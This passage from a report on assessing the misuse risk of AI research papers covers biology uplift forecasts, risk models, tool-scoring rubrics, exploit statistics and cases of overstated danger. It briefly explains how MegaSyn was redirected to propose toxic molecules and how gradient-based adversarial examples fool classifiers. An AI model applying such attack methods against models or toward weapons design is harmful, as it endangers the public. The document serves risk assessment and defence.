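Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5% a year, because the chance of getting through the decade without one is 97% at the lower risk and still 86% at the higher. Forecasts of rare catastrophes therefore need an indirect test, and the Active Site laboratory trial provided one.

### Forecasting the Active Site trial

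Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the three core tasks with AI, and how many would with only the internet. The table gives the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (percentage points) |
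|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the last column shows that the superforecasters were better mainly at judging how hard the work was. They expected almost as much help from AI as the virologists did, with medians for the two groups of novices that were 8 points apart, compared with the virologists' 10. Both gaps exceed the largest gain in the trial's confidence interval. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain the superforecasters' error. If 16% of novices with AI could do the work, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 280 trials.

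Virologists may underestimate the difficulty because these techniques are routine for them. The trial's organisers had also been too optimistic. Everyone had reason to expect a large effect because of earlier test scores. According to METR's essay about the trial, o3 had recently outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general overestimate. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples they redrew from the data. They also scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and the top fifteen were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. One trial is not enough to justify leaving specialists off a panel, but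 it is a good reason to include some people with a record of accurate forecasts.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell in 26 cases, stayed the same in 30 and rose in nine. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved much closer together. At first, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and some may have shifted their answers to be closer to the group's.

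Participants also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

There are good reasons to expect the risk to rise more slowly than the uplift. The forecast included accidental releases and attacks by states or trained scientists, which depend little on what novices can do. If the risk from novices grew in proportion to their success, a doubling of the total risk would mean that novices had accounted for a quarter of the original risk. An attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out, and the trial measured only skill. Anyone who multiplies a society's risk by the uplift from a trial therefore assumes that all of the risk comes from people like the participants and that only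 a lack of skill holds them back.

### Overrating transfer and underrating speed

The forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did, but predictions of AI's own progress have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what AI had since achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters only 9.7%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025. Forecasts were also too slow for AI's performance on the Virology Capabilities Test and for its ability to write the exploits needed for a major computer worm.

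Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so this isn't a general tendency to underestimate technology. Superforecasters and specialists had almost the same overall accuracy across the 38 questions.

The largest body of evidence on forecasts of experiments comes from outside AI. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

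Those findings suggest that an assessor should trust a panel's ranking of ten papers more than its estimate of how much any one of them advances a harmful capability. If the panel has a record of predicting effects twice as large as the real ones, the assessor can halve its next estimate. The findings also suggest not giving extra weight to the panelists who sound most certain.

Experts may therefore overestimate transfer and underestimate speed. When they estimate how much risk AI will pose in a given year, the two errors partly cancel, because they expect weaker models than will exist but overestimate how much those models would help. But both errors can exaggerate the effect of a single paper. Suppose a panel thinks that the faster voice adds 0.008 to each attempt's chance of success and that rivals need 24 months to match it. At 1,000 attempts a year, the panel would expect the paper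 to cause 16 extra thefts over those two years. If the true gain is half as large and rivals need only 12 months, the paper causes four extra thefts.

Faster progress can also make a paper more dangerous, because better AI assistants help less skilled readers turn it into a working tool. The panel should consider that risk separately from how soon a rival method will appear. A trend line may be the better guide to when a rival method will appear, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

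The evidence that experts overrate transfer is still thin for dangerous skills, and comes mainly from one laboratory trial with models from mid-2025. In the computer-based trial, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy, so a forecaster who knew only the laboratory result might have guessed too low. Parry and colleagues' participants now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025.

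Accuracy on short-term questions is also little help in judging who is right about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

### From a test score to a yearly risk

A panel's overall estimate of risk gives little idea of why its members disagree. A model splits the estimate into parts that they can argue about separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one for a single threat, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It multiplies five quantities to get the yearly risk:

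people of a given type × share who could make the virus × share who would get past the police and other defences × share who would try that year × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic.

Multiplying the risk by a sixth quantity, the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, gives the expected harm. Righetti estimated the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey, with separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else.

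Righetti then uses the model to estimate the effect of two hypothetical test results: a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges rate the attack plans that people write with AI as satisfactory. The estimated yearly risk of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02–1.4% before and 0.15–13% after. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

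Most of the increase comes from people without doctorates. The share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%, and Righetti also doubles the share of capable graduates who would try, so their part of the risk grows 22-fold. The doctorate holders' part only doubles. A laboratory trial could measure the change in how many graduates are able to make the virus, but no trial can measure the change in how many of those would try, so half of the graduates' final contribution depends on a guess about motives.

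Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own inputs. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is reassuringly close to his estimate, but they were responding to his model and evidence, so the two are not independent.

Righetti's sevenfold increase and the rough doubling that Parry and colleagues found are closer in absolute terms than as ratios, at about 0.85 and 0.4 percentage points a year. The ratios differ partly because Righetti's baseline covers only lone attackers and very small groups, while the baseline from Parry and colleagues' panel includes accidents and every other kind of attacker. The two studies also assumed different laboratory results, so there is no reason to expect their estimates to match exactly.

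A single paper would normally change one input slightly. If a published method raised the share of science graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 1.1%, the graduates' part of the risk would rise by a tenth. The total would rise by less than 0.015 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty about the baseline. An assessor can still use the model to see which group the paper affects and whether that group accounts for much of the risk. Righetti has published the model as an online calculator, so critics can replace any input they dispute.

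The cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues connect test scores to risk more directly. Experts estimate each of the four factors in expected harm, assuming that AI can solve benchmark tasks of a stated difficulty. When a new AI model comes out, an assessor can use its score to find the risk estimate without reconvening the panel. The approach stops working once models solve the whole benchmark, because every later model then gets the same risk estimate.

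Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds for one of nine scenarios. They agreed more about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Panels are therefore least reliable for the most advanced results, which are often the ones that cause alarm.

Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, because finding nine experts for each of nine scenarios would have been difficult. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, and they expressed less uncertainty. Using these simulated experts, Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values, but that is a weak safeguard when human experts disagree.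 In their companion paper on method, they acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check any such model against.

Someone assessing a paper can use the method by showing the panel the results of direct tests. For the faster voice, the panel would see the delay before each reply and the share of calls on which the speech broke down, then estimate the chance that the voice would deceive an employee. The organisers can also ask for an estimate at half that delay, so that it is available if other researchers later achieve it.

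### Scoring individual tools

Elicitation takes too long to use on every paper. A scoring rubric is faster. Assessors rate each tool on a few fixed criteria and combine the ratings into a band. The closest existing example to rating single papers is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. It covers specialised software tools, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will change, and researchers first describe many of these tools in papers.

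*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a slide presentation from RAND Europe, describes how a team selected and scored these tools. The team divided the field into eight categories and found 1,131 tools, 890 through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches. It judged that 367 might be at the frontier of capability, and chose 57 of these to represent different tasks and designs. It then scored each tool on the abilities that would be useful for misuse, and on its maturity and availability.

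Of the 57 tools, 13 scored in the red band of the index, meaning that action is recommended, and 15 in the amber band, meaning that each case needs a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and adds that eight of those 13 tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The 23% comes from a sample chosen for advanced capability, so it is not an estimate of the share of dangerous tools among all 1,131.

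The index is more useful for choosing which tools to examine first than for estimating what each one adds. Its two scores don't include a comparison with older tools, so a new program that does the same as a freely available one could still be placed in the red band. The scores also don't account for who would use the tool or what else an attack would require. Zakaria recommends that future assessments include threat modelling, cost-benefit analysis and direct tests of the priority tools.

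RAND has also developed a scoring tool that does include the actor. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for language models, one part of the tool assesses the actor's capacity and the other scores the biological change the actor wants to make. An assessor could do the same for papers in other fields, scoring the attacker separately from the step that the paper makes easier.

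Any rubric also needs a rule for combining scores, and the rule can change the ranking. Suppose one tool scores 5 out of 5 for capability and 1 for availability, while another scores 3 for both. Adding the scores gives both tools 6, but multiplying them gives the first tool 5 and the second 9. Multiplication makes more sense if a tool that nobody can obtain is harmless however capable it is, but it treats a capability score of 4 as twice as dangerous as a 2, which isn't what the scores mean. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) presents its risk tiers as a rough guide for coordinating policy, not as a validated scale, and notes that the same capability can belong in different tiers in different contexts.

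Outsiders cannot easily check the index, because it doesn't name the tools it scored. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take this to be a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. When they studied regulation of protein-design tools, the category with the most tools needing immediate action, they had to build a substitute list from another database. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from scoring the same tools and checking whether they get the same bands. A journal that used a rubric could have two people score each paper separately, then publish how often they agreed without naming the papers.

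Scores also go out of date, even if the tool never changes. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could manage the first steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. A tool that was safe because few people could operate it would then deserve a higher risk score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the original approach as mostly static and outlines a replacement that would search for new tools automatically and update its assessments. The replacement will also include a calculator for developers to rate their own tools, though RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

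For a single paper, the easiest improvement is to score the best earlier tool with the same rubric, for the same actor and on the same day. If the new method and the earlier tool get the same score on every criterion, the paper probably adds little that the rubric can detect. If the new method scores higher on one criterion, such as ease of use, the assessor knows to ask a panel about that criterion or test it directly.

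## Tracing published methods into real use

Once a paper has been public for some time, an assessor can check whether people are using its method rather than only predict that they will. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording who the users were, what they did and how often, because any of these may differ from what analysts expected. For example, an analyst might fear that terrorists will ask a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, but find that they ask it to help choose the time and place of a conventional attack.

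The assessor also has to connect the use to the paper. The best evidence is material copied into a criminal tool, such as the paper's code, its trained weights or an unusual programming mistake. If the tool only does the same kind of thing, its makers may have got the idea elsewhere. Even a certain connection doesn't establish how much the paper added, because fraudsters who use its faster voice cloning may have given up older software that worked nearly as well.

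### Where traces appear

| Where to look | What an assessor can count | What stays hidden | Earliest likely signal after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions whose patents cite the paper | Secret tools, and whether anyone uses the invention | Two years or more |
| Public repositories | Downloads, copies and adapted models | Private copies and what people do with them | Days |
| AI companies' misuse reports | Accounts the company caught | Other companies' customers and privately run models | Months |
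| Security firms' reports | Attacks on clients and decoy computers | Attacks elsewhere, and scams that involve no hacking | Weeks to months |
| Incident databases | Cases that someone reported | Victims who kept quiet or never noticed | Months |
| Court records | Offenders whom prosecutors charged or victims sued | Everyone who escaped | Years |
| Journalism | Cases with a leak, a victim or a willing source | Dull, secret or distant cases | Weeks to years |

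These delays are rough estimates and assume that criminals adopt the method quickly. An assessor who checks after six months will usually have little evidence beyond download counts.

Downloads measure interest, but much of it comes from students, defenders and automated programs. Adapted models are more informative because somebody had to work on them, and their descriptions sometimes reveal the purpose, as with image models tailored to depict a particular person. Published code can also be useless. CIO Dive reported that the security company VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 programs for exploiting software flaws in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before. AI had written much of the additional code, and a lot of that code did not work. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) proposes measuring how popular such code is on the code-sharing site GitHub. This would help an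 assessor ignore code that nobody wants, but it wouldn't show whether the interest came from attackers or curious defenders.

Journalists can find information that no technical record contains. Goldstein and Sastry describe reporters who interview offenders, read criminal forums and obtain leaked chats or purchase records. Court files can be just as detailed if they include a defendant's messages and software, but prosecutors have little reason to name the research paper behind a tool in an indictment. Incident databases are better for comparing many cases. Those in aviation and healthcare also record near misses. That would be useful here because a failed attempt to use a published method shows that someone wanted to use it and where they got stuck.

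### Patents that cite computer-vision papers

In the largest attempt to follow machine-learning papers into applications, published in Nature in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied surveillance. According to the publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from between 1990 and 2020 from a leading conference on computer vision (the branch of AI that interprets images), and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

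Kalluri and colleagues closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. With a sample of 100, the true figure for papers could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. For the full collection, they used software to search for a list of surveillance-related words, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered the study when it was still a preprint. The number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

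Researchers in the field often call whatever a program detects an "object", even if it is a person. Close reading was therefore necessary, because a search for words such as "person" would miss some of the relevant work.

However, the definition is broad. Extracting data about people includes detecting pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them. Study co-author Luca Soldaini told 404 Media in response that such cars record people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. That is a privacy problem, but police could use the footage even if the car's software couldn't detect pedestrians, so it doesn't show that the detection method caused the surveillance.

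A patent is also weak evidence of use, because many owners never build what they patent. The patent may cite a paper only as background, and a patent examiner may have added the citation. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so the change in their share would be better evidence of the field's direction.

Kalluri and colleagues counted papers and patents, not cameras or people under watch, but some accounts of their study have blurred the difference. They wrote of papers "linked to downstream surveillance-enabling patents", in a passage quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). The announcement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane's university, instead ranked Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions "producing the most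 surveillance".

Patents are still a good place to start if the concern is use by a company or a government supplier. An assessor can check whether the patent's legal claims rely on the paper's method, then look for a product, a purchasing contract and evidence that the buyer used it. Because criminals don't patent their tools, a patent search is nearly useless for fraud or malware.

### How often attackers exploit published software flaws

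Computer security has much better records than machine learning of what happens after publication. Most publicly disclosed software flaws receive an identification number, and security firms watch for attacks on each numbered flaw. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports observed attacks on only about 6% of 237,687 published flaws.

Newer data give a similar figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* reports that the company has seen attackers exploit more than 18,000 flaws. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the latest version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each flaw's chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, covers more than 318,000. The ratio is about 5.7%, although the two numbers come from separate collections. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With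 EPSS*, puts the share at 5–7%, and NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that found 5%.

Lower figures usually measure something different. CIO Dive reported that attackers exploited less than 1% of flaws over the past year, but that rate covers one year rather than a flaw's whole life. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in those months, but many of the 495 were published earlier. The ratio fell partly because the number of published flaws grew by 45% in half a year while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%.

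Much of the exploitation counted in the 6% is minor. Half of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's data never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% turned up in more than 10% of organisations. An assessor concerned with widespread harm should therefore start with an estimate well below 6%.

### Adjusting the rate for one paper

A base rate describes a typical case, and the assessor then asks how the paper differs from it. The calculation is easiest in odds:

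new odds = old odds × (share of used methods with a feature ÷ share of unused methods with it).

Suppose an assessor starts with a 6% chance that criminals will adopt a method, or odds of 0.064, and the paper comes with working code. If 60% of the methods that criminals adopted had working code, against 15% of the rest, the odds rise fourfold to 0.26, a probability of about 20%. Suppose the method also needs expensive hardware, as did 10% of adopted methods and 30% of the others. The odds then fall by two-thirds, and the probability drops to about 8%. These shares are invented, and the second step is correct only if having working code and needing expensive hardware are unrelated. Working code, an easy installer and a popular repository are nearly the same advantage, so counting all three would exaggerate it.

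Time without a known attack is also evidence. Half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited were first attacked within 139 days of publication. Of 1,000 new flaws, about 60 would therefore be attacked eventually, 30 of them by then and 30 later. A flaw with no known attack after 139 days still has a chance of roughly 30 in 970, or 3.1%, of being attacked later, about half the 6% chance it had at publication.

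For software flaws, EPSS makes such adjustments automatically. Version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.025 on that test, and a perfect ranking scores 1. EPSS can do this because it learns from thousands of known outcomes. Nobody has comparable records for machine-learning papers, so adjustments for a paper depend far more on judgement.

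The 6% estimate is probably too high for an average paper, because most machine-learning methods have honest uses, while almost any outsider's use of a flaw in a product is an attack. But a method such as voice cloning can't be patched, so it may stay useful for longer than a flaw. Even flaws can last a long time. In Cyentia's data, 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago.

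Some of the 6% isn't transfer, because attackers exploited those flaws before publication. According to Garrity, 23% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. If that share applied to all exploited flaws, attackers would have started exploiting about 4.6% of published flaws only after publication. Even among these, some attackers would have found the flaw without help.

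A comparison with more similar papers is often worth a few days' work. An assessor could list 40 voice-cloning papers that were released with code five years ago, then search criminal tools and court files for each paper's method. If three of the methods turn up, the observed rate is 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 20%. The estimate is imprecise, but it comes from the right kind of paper. The list has to include forgotten papers, because starting from notorious methods would make adoption look almost certain.

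### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Counting crimes is harder than counting flaws, because someone has to decide which crimes involved AI. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. They counted 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%). Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

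Siegel and colleagues got this figure by labelling certain gangs as AI-enabled and counting every attack by those gangs. They did not check whether each attack involved AI. If AI had played a part in one in ten of the counted attacks, the figure would have been about 8%.

The labels had little support. For the gang Akira, the paper cited a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the count covered earlier attacks. It also described the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered. Its list of AI-using attackers included state-linked hackers such as APT28, but gave only broad types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and not what AI had contributed.

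The total was also wrong. The paper presented 2,811 as all recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, but its own table lists exactly that many attacks in 2024 alone by ten leading "AI associated" gangs. Removing two of them, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, leaves 2,272. The headline percentage is therefore the remaining eight gangs' share of attacks by a selected group of ten, and it leaves out every other gang.

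Several news outlets repeated the claim. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the attacks and that criminals were using systems that could run a campaign by themselves, from choosing a target to extortion.

Security specialists criticized the paper after reading its method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". He objected that the paper gave no evidence that the gangs used AI, and that it described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said the methodology made him laugh even harder than the title.

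Critics also pointed to a financial conflict of interest. The technology news site Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The paper urged companies to invest in AI-based defences, so a company in that market had reason to welcome an alarming number. The conflict was a good reason to check the arithmetic before repeating the number, though it doesn't prove the number wrong.

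MIT Sloan removed the paper, posted a note that an update was under way, and gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title. Siegel said the main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points may be right, but the paper contains no usable estimate of how much ransomware involves AI.

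Someone tracing a paper's influence might find that a gang once downloaded the paper's code and wrongly blame the code for all the gang's crimes. A better study would draw a random sample of attacks, look for the paper's method in each, and report how many had too little evidence to judge.

### What reports from 2026 can trace

The most careful count from 2026 is Garrity's, which covers 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws in the same period was close, at 1.4%, but the two figures measure different things, and attackers had had little time to use many of the AI-found flaws. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from its own AI-assisted search. Of these, 126 had become published flaws with identification numbers, and attackers had exploited one. That low number is weak evidence about the other findings, since outsiders could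 not yet read about most of them.

These numbers also don't show how often attackers use AI. An attacker can exploit a flaw that AI found with ordinary tools, or use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found. Garrity's counts don't separate criminals from states either.

Garrity concludes that the effect of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest", and that the available evidence doesn't justify the alarm. The data support that for attacks known by mid-2026. Disclosures have kept growing since then, and Empirical Security reports that they have more than tripled this year, while the number of exploited flaws has not kept pace. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so it is too early to know whether they will catch up.

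Evidence that attackers use AI is often indirect. Elastic, a security company, cited the style of one malicious program as a sign that a language model had written parts of it. Its status messages were unusually wordy, and some contained long dashes, which people rarely type in code. Such clues are suggestive, but careful criminals can delete them, so they mainly expose careless ones. At best, the style suggests the use of some language model, not of a particular paper's method, since language models' abilities come from thousands of papers.

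Attackers now also target AI products. VulnCheck knew of 28 flaws in these products that had been exploited, and saw ten of them used against its decoy computers. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, intruders stole passwords and access keys, probably including some for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. An intruder who uses a stolen key appears in the AI company's records as the legitimate customer.

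None of this evidence leads back to a particular machine-learning paper. Garrity could follow AI-found flaws because each had a number and a credited discoverer, and other firms recorded attacks under the same number. Machine-learning methods have no such numbers. Researchers could make tracing easier by giving released code and weights a stable identifier, although a rewritten version of the code would no longer carry it.

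### Secret use and selective sight

Every count of misuse is too low because some cases stay secret, and the missing cases probably differ from the known ones. States and skilled gangs hide better than beginners, so known misuse tends to look clumsier than misuse as a whole. Goldstein and Sastry cite Baram, Vićić and Gartzke, who studied cyberattack databases and warn that collecting more public cases can make this bias worse.

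AI companies have detailed records, but only of their own customers. Every case in a company's misuse report involves its AI, so a reader who knows crime mainly from such reports will overestimate how much of it depends on AI. The reports also understate the use of openly downloadable models, because that use doesn't appear in any company's logs. A company may also see a request without learning what happened next. For example, a flattering political message could be ordinary campaigning or part of a foreign influence operation, depending on who posts it and where. Goldstein and Sastry add that no outside body verifies whether AI companies would catch a particular kind of misuse.

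Each security firm also sees only some of the exploitation. VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about one in eight. Seventy-nine sources were the first to report at least one of the 495, and Patchstack, which was first most often, was first for 70. The dates are also imperfect. *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that the listing date in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws doesn't show when exploitation began.

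Two independent sources can be used to estimate roughly how many cases both have missed. If one contains 30 cases, the other contains 20 and six appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100, of which 56 are in neither source. If both contain mainly the same conspicuous cases, the true total is higher than this estimate. Reports from two AI companies are a poor pair because their customers may barely overlap, and the formula would then give an enormous total even if each company caught almost everyone who misused its own service.

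The assessor can also calculate what a fruitless search means. Let u be the chance, before the search, that criminals use the method, and d the chance that the search would find such use. The chance that they use it although the search found nothing is

u(1 − d) ÷ (1 − ud).

If an assessor estimates a 20% chance that a method has been misused, and a search would find 90% of such cases, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the search would find only 30%, the estimate falls to 15%. A report of "no known misuse" should therefore state where the assessor looked and how likely the search was to find any misuse that had occurred. That likelihood may be very small for a voice method that fraudsters can run on their own laptops.

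## Papers whose danger was overstated, premature or missed

Once an assessor knows how people have used a method, they can compare that with what commentators predicted when the paper came out. Four cases have left enough of a record for this comparison. Commentators overstated the danger of software that designed toxic molecules and of images altered to fool classifiers. They were premature about AI agents that exploited known software flaws. Few foresaw what people would do with cheap methods for training an image generator to reproduce a particular person's face. These verdicts concern how far the methods had moved from research into practical use as of December 2026, not the quality of the research.

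### Toxic molecules in six hours

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-design AI. The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes and scores molecules. It normally avoids molecules that look toxic, but Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, made it search for them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than an established nerve agent.

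Urbina, Ekins and two specialists in dual-use research described the exercise in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022. They claimed that someone could design potentially toxic molecules on a computer with little effort, time or money. That was true, but it showed only that one step of an attack was plausible. The team did not check whether anyone could make the new molecules, and it neither made nor tested any. The 40,000 molecules are therefore a computer's predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked.

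In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the team explains that it wanted to demonstrate the problem to a conference about misuse. It stopped once MegaSyn had rediscovered known weapons, because the team considered that enough validation. It had used data and software that anyone could get, and it left out many details, some at the request of the journal and its reviewers. Several people emailed to ask for the molecules, and the team refused. It had a good reason not to gather some of the missing evidence, since making and testing the molecules would have created the danger the paper warned about.

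Critics replied that design was not the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, pointed out that people in the field already knew how to use a toxicity model to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and could do it in a few hours for about $100 of computing. The models could not reliably predict whether a molecule was practical to manufacture, and a weapon needs properties besides toxicity. Old chemical weapons are also lethal enough that an attacker has little reason to look for new ones.

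Suppose a group of trained chemists planning an attack would choose a workable agent 95% of the time without AI, and would then complete all the remaining steps 2% of the time. Its overall chance of success would be 1.9%. A perfect design tool would raise that to 2.0%, whether it proposed 40,000 molecules or 40 million.

Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, disagreed, telling Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. She could be right about an attacker who needed a new agent. Von Csefalvay accepted that an agent able to escape existing controls would be attractive, but thought the models of the time did not help anyone find one. His low estimate would need to be redone for software that did help.

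No publicly known attack since 2022 has used a chemical weapon designed by AI. Because weapons programmes are secret, four years without a known attack is only weak evidence that the paper's danger was overstated. An assessor could have judged the danger more accurately within days, without anyone making a molecule, by asking a few historians of weapons programmes which steps had caused past efforts to fail.

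### Images altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that looks normal to a person but that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. If a model f correctly gives an image x the label y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, while x′ differs from x by no more than a small amount ε.

The best-known way to find an adversarial example uses the model's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the model's error. Tiny changes work because their effects add up. A simplified model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.02 or −0.02 and add the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by one unit in the direction given by the gradient, the total moves by 200. Shifts in random directions typically move it by only about 2, because they mostly cancel out.

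Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks since 2013, and some have warned that these attacks could make self-driving cars misread their surroundings or help malware evade detectors. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda pointed out that gradient-based attacks had caused no documented harm by early 2025.

Most of the research on fooling machine-learning models had left out the rest of the system around the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that only 20% had experimented on real machine-learning systems. More than a quarter never mentioned costs or other economic questions. At Facebook, where one of the team worked, the classifier that checks a post for spam or nudity is the last of four layers of defence. The earlier layers look for automated behaviour,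 fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity, and spammers who are blocked usually can't tell which layer caught them. A method for fooling the classifier helps them only with the last layer, which they may never reach.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks. A security company gave them 9,174 web pages from July 2022 that its detector had found hard to classify as phishing or genuine. They went through about half of the pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of a company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires computing a model's gradients. They acknowledge that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page without asking the attacker, but attackers who can evade a detector by blurring a logo have little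 reason to use a harder method.

In one competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, using any method they liked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent the fewest queries to the detectors, 320, but they were two people who took 42 days and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. Another contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on the twelfth day. Academic papers often rate attacks by the number of queries, which would rank the winners' attack first, but a criminal paying for labour would prefer the solo contestant's.

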